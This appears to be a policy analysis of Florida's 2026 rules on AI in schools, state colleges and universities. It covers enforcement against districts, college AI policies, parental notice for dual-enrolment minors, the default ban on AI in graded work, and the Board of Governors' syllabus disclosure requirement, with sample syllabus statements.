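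Some districts have little money or staff time to spare. Broward's $4.7 billion budget for 2026–27 does not guarantee teachers a raise, according to WLRN's *'Tired of broken promises'* (2026), and in April its board debated cutting 800 jobs. Coral Springs FL News' *Teacher absences, graduation venues, AI talks lead Broward School Board meeting* (2026) reported that Anna Fusco, president of the Broward Teachers Union, named burnout as a main reason for the district's rising use of substitutes.

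The Florida Education Association's support is conditional. Waagmeester reported that its president, Andrew Spar, wanted rules to protect children, openness with parents, secure pupil data, and technology suited to pupils' ages and needs. He also opposed giving teachers extra work without extra support.

The final rule largely meets the conditions on data and age, but it doesn't address workload. Teachers will have to track who has opted in, prepare comparable alternatives, verify authorship and attend training. A district can reduce this work by choosing tools centrally and supplying alternatives with them, so that teachers don't have to create their own. Where the new duties change working conditions, the local union may also be able to bargain over them.

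### What the state can do to a district that fails

The school rule's AI provisions contain no penalty, but the state can enforce State Board rules against districts under section 1008.32 of the Florida Statutes. The Commissioner of Education can investigate an alleged breach and report it to the State Board, which can order the district to comply by a set date. If the district still doesn't comply, the State Board can withhold state funds, bar the district from competitive grants, require regular progress reports or ask the Legislature to act.

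The state has used these powers. In 2021 it withheld money equal to board members' monthly pay from the Alachua and Broward districts for mandating masks without the parental opt-out that a state rule required. More recently, state officials opened an investigation into the Broward board chair's use of public funds to buy a $150 ticket to a political fundraiser. The board moved to tighten its credit card rules within about a week, WLRN reported in April. A district that ignored the AI deadline would run a real risk of state action.

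Poor compliance is less likely to lead to sanctions than open refusal. The department can see at once whether a district has a policy, a public list and a report, but it would have to investigate to learn whether a tutor is viewpoint neutral or an alternative is comparable. A parent's complaint is the most likely reason for it to investigate. Parents can complain to the district and then to the Commissioner, though section 1008.32 gives them no right to sue. The state can act against a charter school most directly through the district that granted the charter, which can decline to renew it or, for a serious breach of the law, end it early.

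## Writing college policies and university syllabus statements

State colleges have less to do under the college rule than districts have under the school rule. They don't have to test tools for accuracy or viewpoint, collect opt-ins or report usage to the state. But the college rule is stricter about graded work, in which colleges must ban AI by default.

### The six areas, checked against an existing policy

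To cover the six areas in the Florida Department of Education's text, trustees can borrow from AI policies that universities wrote before the rule existed. One example is the University of Florida's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 24 March 2026. The college rule doesn't bind the university, but the university's policy would supply much of a state college's first draft.

| Area in the college rule | University of Florida's policy | What a state college would need to add |
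|---|---|---|
| Privacy, copyright and other law | Sensitive data may go only into approved systems; users must respect intellectual property | References to FERPA and the Copyright Act |
| Notice to parents of minors | Nothing | A notice procedure |
| Graded work | Students must follow their instructor's directions | A ban that applies when the instructor has given none |
| Approved tools and uses | A risk review before anyone uses a system, and a list of approved applications | Approved uses, for both teaching and business tools |
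| People covered | Everyone who uses AI in university activities, outside the hospital system | An express mention of guests |
| AI literacy | A definition of "AI fluency" | How students can build skills, and what those skills mean for their education and careers |

A college should be careful about copying the University of Florida's requirement that AI systems be approved before anyone uses them in university activities. The university's definition of those activities includes students' academic work. Read literally, the policy requires approval even for a free chatbot that a student uses to quiz herself before an exam. A state college could require approval only for tools that it supplies, that an instructor assigns or that staff use in their jobs.

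The college rule doesn't define "business tools", but the term presumably means software for running the college, such as a program that reads applicants' transcripts. The policy has to cover approved uses as well as approved tools. A college that has approved a chatbot for drafting emails must still decide whether staff may use it to rank scholarship applicants.

For AI literacy, colleges may consult a framework from the US Department of Labor or write their own. The federal framework covers how AI works, what people use it for, how to direct it, how to check its output and how to use it responsibly. The rule incorporates this framework by reference, which Florida law allows only for the version that existed when the agency adopted the rule, so later federal revisions won't apply automatically. The University of Florida defines AI literacy as using AI effectively, ethically and confidently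 to "amplify individual and business performance". A college could improve on this definition by adding that students should be able to tell when an AI's answer is wrong.

The policies must also appear in handbooks, manuals and forms, including those for contractors. A tutoring company that a college hires should therefore receive them.

### Notice to parents of enrolled minors

Most minors at state colleges are high school pupils earning college credit through dual enrolment. The college must notify their parents when a course has the students use an AI instructional tool directly, but parents can't veto the tool and the college doesn't have to offer an alternative.

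A college's notice covers more products than a school district's, because the college rule's definition isn't limited to generative AI. For example, a college that assigns a 16-year-old a maths platform that uses AI to pick each student's next problem has to tell her parents, while a district can assign the same platform under the school rule without telling parents.

The rule does not set a form or date for the notice, though "will be directly using" implies that parents should receive it before the student starts. The simplest method is to add a line to the dual-enrolment form with a link to a list of courses and their AI tools. FERPA is unlikely to prevent this notice, because information about a course's software reveals almost nothing from the student's records. Colleges may also share records with parents who claim the student as a tax dependant.

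Some dual-enrolment courses are taught at the high school by one of its own teachers. If the district supplies the chatbot, the school rule applies and a parent must opt in. If the college supplies it, a notice may be enough. When it is unclear who supplied the chatbot, the school should ask the parent to opt in and provide a notice that meets both rules.

### The default ban in graded work

A college's policy must prohibit students from using AI "to work on a graded assignment or assessment" unless the instructor of the course or programme explicitly permits it. If the instructor never mentions AI, students therefore can't use it for graded work. At the University of Florida, students must follow the instructor's directions, but the AI policy doesn't settle whether they may use AI when the instructor gives none.

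"Work on" is much wider than "write" because it includes asking a chatbot to suggest a topic, summarise an article or find the bug in a program. The rule's broad definition of AI also covers systems that make recommendations. A spelling checker recommends corrections, so on a strict reading, a student who accepts a correction in a graded essay has broken the policy.

Nobody is likely to enforce the ban that way, but colleges should still fix the problem, since selective enforcement would be unfair. The college can't simply exempt spelling checkers, because only the instructor can give permission. It can, however, supply standard text for instructors to put in their syllabuses:

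> You may not use AI for graded work unless this syllabus or the assignment says you may. In this course you may always use spelling correction and the homework platform listed above. Approved disability accommodations still apply.

The mention of the homework platform matters because students can't do graded exercises on a platform that uses AI without using AI themselves, so express permission would be safer. The last sentence covers students who write by dictation, for example, since dictation software commonly uses AI and federal disability law may entitle them to use it.

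The default gives students a clear rule when an instructor forgets to set one, but it suits some courses badly. A part-time instructor who takes over a data analysis class a week before term may not think to write an AI policy, and her students will then be barred from tools that employers expect them to know. Chris Hein of Google told university leaders in March that some employers had begun to measure workers' AI use in performance reviews, according to the Florida Board of Governors' *Minutes* (2026). A college could reduce this risk by requiring instructors to choose an AI option before publishing a syllabus.

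The college rule directs trustees to adopt a policy prohibiting certain student conduct, but the rule itself doesn't prohibit students from doing anything. Until trustees adopt that policy, a college that wants to punish a student for using AI has to rely on its existing conduct code and the instructor's directions. Once the ban is in place, instructors will need evidence that a student broke it, and AI detectors are no more reliable as sole proof in college than in school.

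### Companion features and the missing deadline

Like the July draft of the school rule, the college rule excludes products with companion features from its definition of an AI instructional tool. Waagmeester summarised this as a limit on what instructional tools could do, but the text doesn't forbid colleges to provide such products. WUWF's *Florida eyes AI rules for state colleges* (2026) more accurately described them as a category that instructional tools do not include.

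A college counselling centre could therefore offer lonely students a companion chatbot, subject to privacy law and any general rules the trustees set for AI. If a 16-year-old used the chatbot in a course, the college would not have to notify her parents, although it would have to notify them about an ordinary algebra tutor. Her high school could not adopt a policy that deployed the same chatbot. A vendor could exempt a tutor from the notice requirement by giving it a persona designed to befriend students.

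Most college students are adults who can choose a companion product for themselves, which is a reasonable argument for treating colleges differently from schools, but it doesn't justify less protection for college students who are minors. Trustees can give minors the same protection in college as in school by requiring notice for any AI product that a minor uses in a course and by barring companion products for minors.

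The rule also sets no deadline for adopting the policies, and there is none in the summary in the Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of New Rule 6A-14.0719* (2026). If the rule took effect in October, trustees already have a duty to act. Chapter 120 groups state colleges with school districts, so trustees who adopt a policy as a formal rule probably need to give the same 28 days' notice. A board that published its notice in mid-January could vote in mid-February, after the spring term had begun. In the meantime, instructors can put their own AI rules in their spring syllabuses. Trustees who delayed indefinitely would risk action by the State Board, which can enforce its rules against colleges under the same statute it uses against districts.

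### How the syllabus requirement reached the Board of Governors

The Board of Governors created its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in early 2026. The task force first met on 25 March in Pensacola, where members questioned Hein and the provosts of three universities. Much of the discussion was about jobs. The board's chair, Alan Levine, said it was frightening that the system might produce a 35% unemployment rate for students, according to WLRN's *University leaders grapple with the upside and downside of AI* (2026).

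Joe Glover, the University of Florida's interim provost, advised the Florida Board of Governors to consult individual departments, whose professors know how AI is changing their fields. Elizabeth Bejar, the provost of Florida International University, wanted AI in every discipline and more emphasis on critical thinking. The board's minutes don't record any discussion of syllabuses.

The syllabus requirement appeared three months later, in slides dated 24 June. Sikes and Nelson (2026), in *Public Notice of Intent to Amend Board of Governors' Regulations*, gave "Policy clarification & update" as the reason for amending Regulation 1.001. Waagmeester wrote that the decision started with the task force, but the published papers suggest that board staff had drafted the requirement before the task force considered it. The Florida Board of Governors' *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*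 (2026) page first lists the wording on the agenda for a meeting on 2 September, scheduled for 20 minutes. The board marked the item "For Information", so members weren't asked to vote on it.

By then the requirement had been delayed once. On 22 June, Levine announced that he had put off several agenda items until the board could discuss problems with university governance, according to a statement from the Florida Board of Governors (2026). The board was due to consider possible changes to its governance regulations three days later, and a committee had asked for an outside expert (Florida Board of Governors, *Governance Discussion*, 2026). Regulation 1.001 sets out the trustees' powers, so the governance concerns probably explain its delay.

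The September agenda fits this explanation. The Florida Board of Governors (2026) lists three other regulations from the June batch, on examinations and admissions, for final approval, but lists Regulation 1.001 only as a new notice of intent. The board described the AI provision identically in June and September, so AI is unlikely to have caused the delay. Governance may not fully explain it either, since a regulation on shorter bachelor's degrees also returned as a new notice.

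Universities have no duty to comply yet, as no final vote was on record by early December. The task force had not published its report either, and on 4 December its page listed only the March and September meetings. Its chair, Ed Haddock, had promised a work plan for the rest of 2026 with feedback from students and faculty. The task force's 11 members include Kimberly Dunn, who reports to the board for the faculty senates, and Ian Seibert, who reports for the Florida Student Association. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 899* (2026) proposed a separate task force for universities and state colleges, whose presidents would appoint faculty members from a mix of disciplines.

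### The neutrality policy and the public syllabus

The same amendment would require trustees to keep their universities neutral on contentious political and social issues. Some campuses have already started. The University of Florida's *Policy on Institutional Neutrality* (2025), which went to a trustees' committee last December, covers issues not directly related to the university's mission, governance or operations. This neutrality limits what the university says as an institution, so it shouldn't affect a professor's decision about AI in her course.

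An earlier measure will have more effect on how the AI statement works. On 6 November 2025 the board approved an amendment to Regulation 8.003, which requires universities to post current syllabuses for every course and section. Under the amendment, syllabuses must include the readings, assignments and method of grading (Florida Board of Governors, 2025). Individualised courses such as internships and dissertations are exempt from posting. Universities must post the material 45 days before classes begin, according to NTD's *Florida University System to Require More Transparency on What’s Taught*, and keep syllabuses public for five years, according to the headline of Times Higher Education's *Florida board says syllabuses must be made public for five years* (2025).

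A professor whose course starts on 23 August would therefore have to settle her AI policy by 9 July. AI products can change substantially in those six weeks, so a policy that covers kinds of use will stay current longer than one that names a particular chatbot. The board's description of the AI requirement doesn't address changes during term. A sensible university policy would allow such changes if the professor tells students in writing and doesn't apply a new restriction to work they have already started.

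The posting rule also makes the AI statement easy to add. The University of Florida has adopted the Simple Syllabus platform to comply with it, according to the University of Florida College of Education's *FPC Meeting, February 23, 2026* (2026). A university with a common platform could add a compulsory AI field and see at once which syllabuses lack a statement. But a compulsory field may encourage professors to paste in the same paragraph every term. Some universities elsewhere reduce this problem by supplying one fixed paragraph on university policy and another that each professor must adapt to the course.

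### What a disclosure settles

Under the Florida Board of Governors' requirement, a university syllabus would include "a disclosure of faculty use and permitted student use of artificial intelligence". Students would know before the first assignment whether they may use AI, and would have something to cite if a professor later accused them of cheating. The requirement doesn't set a default for a professor who leaves the statement out. State colleges prohibit AI use when nothing is said about it, and many students transfer from one system to the other after two years.

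"Faculty use" is the harder half. The board's description doesn't define it or specify how much detail a professor must give.

| Situation | Must the syllabus mention it? | What the statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI grades essays or drafts the comments | Almost certainly | Whether a student can ask for a human grader |
| A chatbot helps to prepare lectures | Probably | How much help counts as use |
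| A detector checks papers for AI writing | Probably, since most detectors are AI systems | What the professor may do with the result |
| A teaching assistant grades with AI | Unclear, because an assistant may not count as faculty | Whether the professor has to ask |
| Students use AI to revise for an exam | Unclear, because "permitted use" may mean only assessed work | Whether silence allows it |

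Disclosing a use of AI in the syllabus doesn't make it lawful. A professor who uploads students' essays to her personal chatbot account may be sharing education records with a company that has no agreement with the university. The University of Florida requires staff to put restricted data only into systems it has approved, and to check the output regularly for accuracy. It doesn't require professors to tell students when they use AI to help with grading, unless another rule requires disclosure.

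### Two sample statements

The first statement is for an upper-level marketing course, and the second is for first-year writing. Both cover the professor's use of AI as well as the students'.

> **AI in this course (permissive)**
>
> You may use AI for every assignment except the two in-class exams. Use a tool from the university's approved list, and do not enter other people's private information. With each assignment, write two or three sentences about which tool you used and what you changed or rejected. You are responsible for every fact and source you submit. I use AI to draft practice questions and find examples for lectures, and I check the results. I do not use it to grade. If that changes, I will tell you in writing before the next assignment.

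> **AI in this course (restrictive)**
>
> You may not use AI for graded work, including choosing a topic, outlining, summarizing sources, translating and rewriting. You may use ordinary spelling correction, and approved disability accommodations still apply. Write your drafts in the shared course document, which saves earlier versions. If I doubt that you wrote a paper, I will ask you to discuss it with me before I do anything else. I do not use AI to prepare lessons, comment on drafts or grade, and I do not use AI detectors.

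At a state college, the first statement would count as explicit permission, and the second would state the default. The restrictive statement lists specific activities because students disagree about whether asking for an outline counts as using AI. If a professor forbids only AI "writing", students will probably dispute whether that covers outlines in the middle of term.

### Academic freedom and the students' side

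Florida professors have raised concerns about academic freedom mainly over the public posting of syllabuses. Times Higher Education reported that faculty at some universities argued that posting had less to do with transparency than with chilling academic freedom. The AI statement would give critics one more item to search. Few professors or student groups appear to have commented publicly on the AI requirement itself.

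The board defended posting by saying that students need the information to make informed decisions (Sikes and Nelson, 2025, *Board of Governors Regulations*). That argument is stronger for rules on student use of AI than for reading lists, because a student can't follow a rule she doesn't know about, and the professor still decides what the rule is. The legal objection also looks weaker than the one in *Pernell v. Lamb*, the case over Florida's limits on what professors may endorse, because a statement of classroom practice doesn't require anyone to take a side.

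Requiring professors to disclose their own use of AI is more intrusive. Professors don't have to reveal that their slides came from a colleague or that a publisher wrote their quiz questions. A careless statement about AI could also end up in a personnel file, because Florida's post-tenure review, which tenured professors normally face every five years, considers non-compliance with board regulations and university policies. A university could limit this risk by requiring disclosure only of uses that affect students directly, such as grading, feedback and AI detection. That might be narrower than the board intends, since lecture preparation is also a faculty use.

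Students also have reasons to want to know how their instructors use AI. In 2025 a student at Northeastern University in Boston found traces of ChatGPT in her professor's lecture notes, although his syllabus restricted students' use of AI. She asked for more than $8,000 of her tuition back, the *New York Times* reported, and the university refused. A disclosure would have told her at the start of the course what to expect, but it wouldn't have settled her real complaint that she had paid to be taught by a person.

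At the March meeting, Dunn asked how instructors without AI experience had learned to teach with it. Glover replied that the University of Florida had relied on existing experts, new hires, training modules and colleagues teaching one another. Professors without such help may find it hard to write a useful syllabus statement, and a ban is the easiest kind to write.

### Policies elsewhere

Other states have mostly required a general policy instead of a line in each syllabus. The University System of Georgia's *New Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires every institution to have policies or procedures for the ethical, responsible and secure use of AI. The University of Tennessee's *Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) carries out a 2024 state law that required the trustees to adopt a policy on AI in teaching and assignments.

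Florida's college rule resembles these measures. The syllabus requirement is much narrower, although it applies to every course. A Florida university could meet it without having any policy on AI in research, admissions or administration. Some universities are writing broader policies anyway. Florida International University's trustees were due to review a proposed university-wide policy in June, according to the agenda for the FIU Board of Trustees' *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Committee Meeting* (2026). The state task force may also recommend something broader. Its September meeting included a presentation on other states' policies. The Florida Board of Governors' *State and University Policies on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes those policies as covering academic integrity, privacy, training and oversight.

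### Whether syllabus statements change what students do

There is little direct evidence on whether students follow written AI policies. The nearest comes from King's Business School in London, which required students to declare on their coursework whether they had used AI. Chahna Gonsalves reported in 2024 that up to 74% of students did not comply. A requirement to disclose AI use is harder to follow than a rule about what is allowed, but the finding suggests that a written requirement has limited effect on its own. The permissive sample statement asks for a similar declaration, so professors who use it can expect many students to skip the explanation unless it earns marks.

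Older research on honour codes is somewhat more encouraging. In a 1993 study of American colleges, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño found less self-reported cheating at colleges with honour codes. Cheating was most strongly associated with how much students thought their peers cheated. Colleges with honour codes also differ from others in many ways, so the codes may not have caused the difference in cheating.

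A syllabus statement is more likely to help after a dispute begins, because it makes it harder for a student to claim not to have known the rule or for a professor to invent one afterwards.

A large university could test whether statements do more than that by randomly assigning sections of first-year courses to use either a brief statement or a detailed one with reminders on each assignment, then surveying students anonymously about forbidden AI use. If 40% would admit to it under the brief statement, the university would need about 360 students in each group to detect a fall to 30%, assuming their answers were independent. With sections of 30 and a modest correlation between classmates' answers (0.05), it would need about 870 students, or 30 sections, in each group. Students may underreport cheating even in an anonymous survey, and a detailed statement could make them more reluctant to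 admit it, so the university should also compare the two groups' marks on supervised work.
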